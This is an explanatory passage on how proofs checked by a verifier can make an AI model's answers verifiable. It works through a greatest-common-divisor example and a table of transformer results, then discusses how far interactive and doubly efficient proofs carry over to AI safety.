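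> Verifiability: the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer, averaged over inputs from a chosen distribution

Researchers prove soundness mathematically and measure verifiability by testing how often the verifier accepts, which requires no answer key. If verifiability is β and the verifier's soundness error is *s* (not the size of a blind spot here), the model is right on at least a share β − *s* of inputs. Verifiability may fall on a different set of inputs, but the soundness guarantee still holds.

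The test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, it is 53. The model proves this by supplying two more numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159.

Both conditions are necessary. A claim of 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. A claim of 1 passes the division test, but no pair of whole numbers satisfies the first equation, because any such combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, so *s* is zero.

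The researchers trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

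These models are almost equally accurate, but the share of their answers that a user can confirm varies widely. With the second kind of training, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, and about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. A rejection was therefore very weak evidence of a mistake, although an acceptance was conclusive evidence that the answer was correct.

When *s* is zero, verifiability equals the completeness rate. Amit and colleagues note that their completeness requirement is the same as Kirchner and colleagues' relaxed version. The two approaches differ on soundness, which Kirchner and colleagues could only test by attacking a learned verifier.

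This standard is hard to apply broadly. Each task needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model. Finding a common divisor is also an easy problem with a short proof that mathematicians have known for centuries.

### What the task has to supply

Repeated checks can guarantee a low error rate only if the task's claims are definitely true or false and each check has a known chance of exposing any false one. For the schedule, that chance comes from a complete list of requirements, which the organiser writes before the dialogue starts. A physics derivation in ordinary prose has no such list. A reviewer could question ten random sentences, but a wrong conclusion might rest on an assumption that none of the sentences states.

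The claim being checked must also match what the user wants to know. For example, comparing a schedule with the records will not reveal errors in the records.

Many computations meet these conditions in principle. Amit and colleagues point out that every yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing power. "Doubly efficient" proofs cover a narrower range of problems, but their honest prover runs in polynomial time and their verifier in nearly linear time. They are still sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

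*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses doubly efficient proofs for AI safety, with a soundness error of 2^−σ for any chosen σ. Zhang and colleagues explain that this approach can include human judgement if the task is written as a computation that occasionally consults a person. The person's judgements then count as correct by definition, so the guarantee does not cover mistakes in them.

There may be no check with a known chance of exposing an error in creative work, contested judgements, or claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. A dialogue with the model may still help a reviewer here, but more rounds of dialogue will not turn a measured acceptance rate into a guarantee.
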